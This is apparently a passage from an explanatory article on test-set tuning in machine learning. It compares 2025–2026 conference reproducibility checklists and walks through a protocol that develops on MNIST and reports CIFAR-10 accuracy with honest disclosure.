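When researchers have already tuned on the test set, or the only published results to compare against were tuned that way, Fregonara and colleagues hope they will say so openly. To be useful to readers, the disclosure has to include how many designs the researchers scored on the test set, over what ranges, and whether they also used the test scores to decide when to stop training.

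If the researchers still have the trained networks and an unused validation split, they can also publish the test score of the network that did best on validation. If they trained on every available image, they can set some aside and retrain the candidates, which doubles the training compute. When neither is possible, m_k σ gives a rough ceiling on the inflation, as long as the researchers didn't create new designs in response to the scores.

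A results table should put scores tuned on the test set in their own column and bold the best score within each column. However, this disclosure may make a researcher who reports tuning on the test set look worse than one who does the same without reporting it.

### Conference checklists in 2025 and 2026

Conferences can require authors to report their tuning, and several now ask for it. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, requires a checklist with every 2026 submission. AAAI (2025) published one for its January 2026 artificial intelligence conference, and IJCAI's *Reproducibility* page has a similar list for 2026. CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, introduced a form on computing resources in 2026. ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for language-processing conferences, has the most specific rules on test data.

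| Venue | What authors have to report about tuning | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Data splits, hyperparameters and how they chose them; whether the project used more computation than the paper reports | Chairs reject papers without the checklist, but authors may answer "no" with a reason |
| AAAI | The number and range of values tried for each hyperparameter, and the selection criterion | Authors answer yes, partial, no or not applicable |
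| IJCAI | The same as AAAI | The form is optional, but reviewers should expect this information before giving the top reproducibility rating |
| CVPR | Hardware; total computation, including failed attempts, is optional | The form is compulsory, but reviewers never see it |
| ACL Rolling Review | The dataset used for tuning, the size of each split, and a validation score beside each test score | Chairs reject papers that systematically leave out answers |

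Of the five venues, only ACL Rolling Review tells authors not to tune on the evaluation data, and it allows exceptions for special circumstances. The NeurIPS checklist covers how authors chose their settings, so an author who tuned on the test set and disclosed it would have answered correctly. None of the five requires authors to state how many times they scored a model on the test set, which readers would need to know to estimate how much the reported accuracy is inflated.

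All of these rules rely on self-reporting. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) analysed the checklists of a 2025 language-processing conference and found that 44.9% of the justifications for a "no" were brief or empty. Since that conference, ACL Rolling Review has required accepted papers to publish their completed checklists (*EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, 2025), so readers can at least see which questions the authors avoided.

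### From MNIST development to a CIFAR-10 report

Suppose a researcher wants to develop a small convolutional network on MNIST and publish its accuracy on CIFAR-10 next to an established baseline. MNIST is so easy that good designs score about the same on it, so the researcher uses it only to narrow the list of candidate designs.

1. Write down 30 designs with different depths, widths and dropout rates, and 30 variants of the baseline.
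2. Train each on 50,000 MNIST digits and score it on the other 10,000 training digits. Keep the best three designs and the best three variants. Leave the MNIST test set alone.
3. Record the six survivors, the changes needed for colour images, and the rules for every later step.
4. Split the CIFAR-10 training images into 45,000 for training and 5,000 for validation, with 500 validation images per class. Remove training images that are copies of test images, for both methods.
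5. For each survivor, try the same ten random combinations of learning rate and weight decay. Pick one winner for the new method and one for the baseline by validation accuracy.
6. Train both winners again on all the remaining training images, for the same number of passes as before, with five random seeds chosen in advance.
7. Score the ten networks once on the 10,000 test images, and report the average for each method.

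This takes 60 short runs on MNIST and 70 on CIFAR-10. Trying all 60 candidates with ten combinations each on CIFAR-10 would take 600 runs. The smaller search may reach a lower accuracy, since MNIST may have eliminated the design that would have been best on photographs. The baseline has the same risk.

At an average accuracy of 94%, the limited number of test images gives each method's score a 95% range of ±0.47 pp. Averaging over five seeds doesn't narrow this range, because all the networks are tested on the same images, but it does reduce the chance that one lucky run decides the comparison.

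The paper should state:

- which dataset served for each choice, and the size of every split;
- how many designs and settings the researcher tried for each method, including abandoned ones, and the ranges searched;
- which parts of the design came from MNIST, which from the CIFAR-10 validation split, and which from someone else's published recipe;
- the validation accuracy of each winner before retraining, beside its average test accuracy and the spread over seeds;
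- how many times anyone on the project scored a network on the CIFAR-10 test set;
- which other datasets the researcher tried, with the results;
- how many copied images the check found, and what happened to them.

If a disappointing test score leads to a second round of tuning, the paper should report both scores and count the test evaluations from both rounds. Reporting only the better of two equally good designs would inflate the result by about 0.13 percentage points on average, assuming independent errors.
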